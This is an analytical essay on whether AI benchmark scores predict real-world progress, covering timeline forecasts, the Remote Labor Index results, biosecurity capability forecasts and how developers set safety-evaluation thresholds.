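In its write-up of the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI names two researchers who disagree about how much benchmarks reveal. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities, and treats rising benchmark scores as a meaningful sign of progress towards advanced AI. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who now works at Google DeepMind, had much longer timelines, mainly because he thought benchmarks were a poor proxy for that progress, not because he expected scores to rise slowly.

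Forecasting records don't settle what a low score means for timelines or dangerous abilities. Respondents with long and short timelines predicted the survey's benchmark scores about equally well. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-term risks.

Erdil gave his current position in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a 27 November podcast debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

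They disagree mainly about a possible feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research keep making better systems with the same amount of computing power, each generation speeding up the next. Erdil thinks the evidence for a long-lasting loop is too weak to justify high confidence in one. Neither position depends on any particular benchmark staying unsolved.

Erdil's timelines have become much shorter, though. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from when he was at Epoch, his median estimate for automating 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years, compared with 13 for Ajeya Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. He now puts full automation, which sounds like a harder target, about 14 years away.

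The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, has a model that forecasts when AI will be able to take over the coding in AI research. The median date is November 2029 with the settings Lifland chose in April 2026, and June 2028 with Kokotajlo's. Both forecast from the trend in test results, but they disagree about how good those results must be before an AI can do the job, which explains much of the gap. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that the AI would need a time horizon of one year of human work at an 80% success rate, while Lifland's is 125 years.

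In the model, switching from Kokotajlo's requirement to Lifland's delays the date by only 14 months. A factor of 125 is about seven doublings, so the horizon would have to double every two months during that time, up from every 3.6 months recently. The forecast evidently assumes that progress will speed up, which is close to what Erdil doubts.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses a measure closer to real work. In surveys seven months apart, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made their coding first 1.25 times and then 4 times as fast. The post treats 20 times as the level at which AI could take over coding, and Kokotajlo's median estimate is that the gain (the multiple minus one) doubles every five months. At that rate, going from a gain of 3 to a gain of 19 would take about 13 months. The post acknowledges that employees probably overestimate their speed-up, but argues that this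 matters little to the trend unless the overestimate is growing.

Others expect fast progress on tests but have considerable doubts about broader automation. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But it puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from about 15%. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it totally wrong to think that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because models still lack basic learning abilities, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

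### What the Remote Labor Index adds

A test made of real work should help show whether test results carry over to work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers. They include animations, architectural plans, audio editing and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

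| Date | Best agent | Accepted | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | −3.7 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | −1.7 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | −0.4 |

The first score amounts to six projects out of 240. Most were cheap, and together they were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Many failures were crude. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, with some videos lasting 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that AI systems were "far from capable" of the range of work that remote workers do.

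They also had people compare the agents' work in pairs and say which was closer to acceptable. Newer models generally did better, even though every model's score was under 3%. This suggested that models were improving on the projects they still failed, but it did not show how soon they would pass.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the 15.8%. Part of that rise probably came from a better harness, which now gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the money ran out. The results don't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

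The score Anthropic reported in November comes to about 99 projects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the gain large and important, and takes it alone as proof that the model can handle previously impossible tasks. If the score's log odds kept rising at their average pace since October 2025, it would reach 90% in about September 2027. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam stalled at about 65%, so this projection may not hold. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because another professional given the same brief would sometimes produce something worse than the original.

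This is better evidence about paid work than a score on exam questions. It favours Lifland's reading, because the objection that benchmarks are a poor proxy for work is weaker when the benchmark consists of work. But the benchmark leaves out a lot of what people do in their jobs. Every brief contains all the information needed, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, along with work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They warn that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people at the excluded kinds of work.

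A client also doesn't know in advance which 41% of the projects will turn out well. The human judges took about 11 minutes per project on average, but they had a professional's version to compare with. Automating the check is difficult too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human judgements of older models overall, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% when people had given it 6.3%. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the model itself was crude.

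The index also casts doubt on using human working time to predict how hard tasks outside software are for AI. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A forecast based on METR's time horizon may therefore be a poor guide to when AI will be able to do most remote jobs.

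Other evidence about work is mixed. In Hong's test, the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee included the top two on Epoch's capability index. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks while the economic effects remained small. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand for freelancers is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Both companies have an interest in that result. But the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose nearly fivefold during 2025, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, which suggests that customers find the models useful for more than doing well on tests.

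### Low scores as reassurance

Developers also test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, and they use low scores as evidence that it could not. A mistake here can do far more damage than a bad forecast about mathematics.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters predicted when AI would reach various abilities. One was the ability to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. Most participants thought this would happen after 2030, but testing showed that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

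The error also affects the experts' risk estimates. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match the top team. Since AI already could, their answers imply a risk five times as high as the 0.3% they gave.

Scores on this test are also easy to misread. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and o3 scored 43.8%. A score of 25% is therefore above the experts' average, though someone who saw a model get that score might have found it reassuring.

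Respondents to the AI Digest survey made a similar error. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, but the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that condition.

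Forecasters made the opposite mistake when they overestimated how much AI would help people in a real laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to succeed. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%.

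So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. As with paid work, a high score on a test doesn't guarantee an equal effect outside it. But few people succeeded in either group of the trial, about four in one and five in the other, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. A 95% interval for the AI group runs from roughly 1% to 13%, which does rule out the forecast of 27%. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak reassurance about those of late 2026.

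### How much margin is enough?

Developers' safety frameworks set ability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. If scores can jump, a developer who waits until a model reaches the dangerous level may have no time to prepare them. Preparing in time matters because safeguards can greatly reduce risk. In one scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert thought company safeguards and legally required screening by suppliers would together cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

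One precaution is to act at a score well below the dangerous level. Another is to test often. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to repeating its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) and every three months. Developers can also try harder to draw out what a model can do, with better prompts, more tools, more time or fine-tuning, which can reveal an ability before it shows up in ordinary use. They also need to test without the model's usual refusals, as Active Site did when it used some models with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

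These precautions probably would not catch a step change in advance. Suppose that a score of 50% on some test marks the dangerous level, and a developer wants an alarm one model earlier. If each new model adds 1.1 to the log odds of success, the alarm should go off at 25%. But on ARC-AGI-3, the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added 3.0 with the same harness. To allow for a step that large, the alarm would have to go off at 4.7%. On a test with 20 tasks, a model with that success rate scores zero 38% of the time.

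A margin wide enough to allow for a sudden jump therefore sets the alarm threshold in the range where scores are least informative. Adding tasks and scoring each step separately would make these scores more informative, but a developer who takes every stray success seriously will still have many false alarms. If those alarms cause serious delays, the developer will be tempted to raise the threshold.

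Frequent testing can still miss a change or find it late. The two ARC-AGI-3 results were eight weeks apart, so a check every three months could have missed the change. Testing every new model before release would catch it, but by then the model exists and the developer's staff may be using it. Trials with real people are more realistic than question sets but slower. Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks, as long as the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 results.
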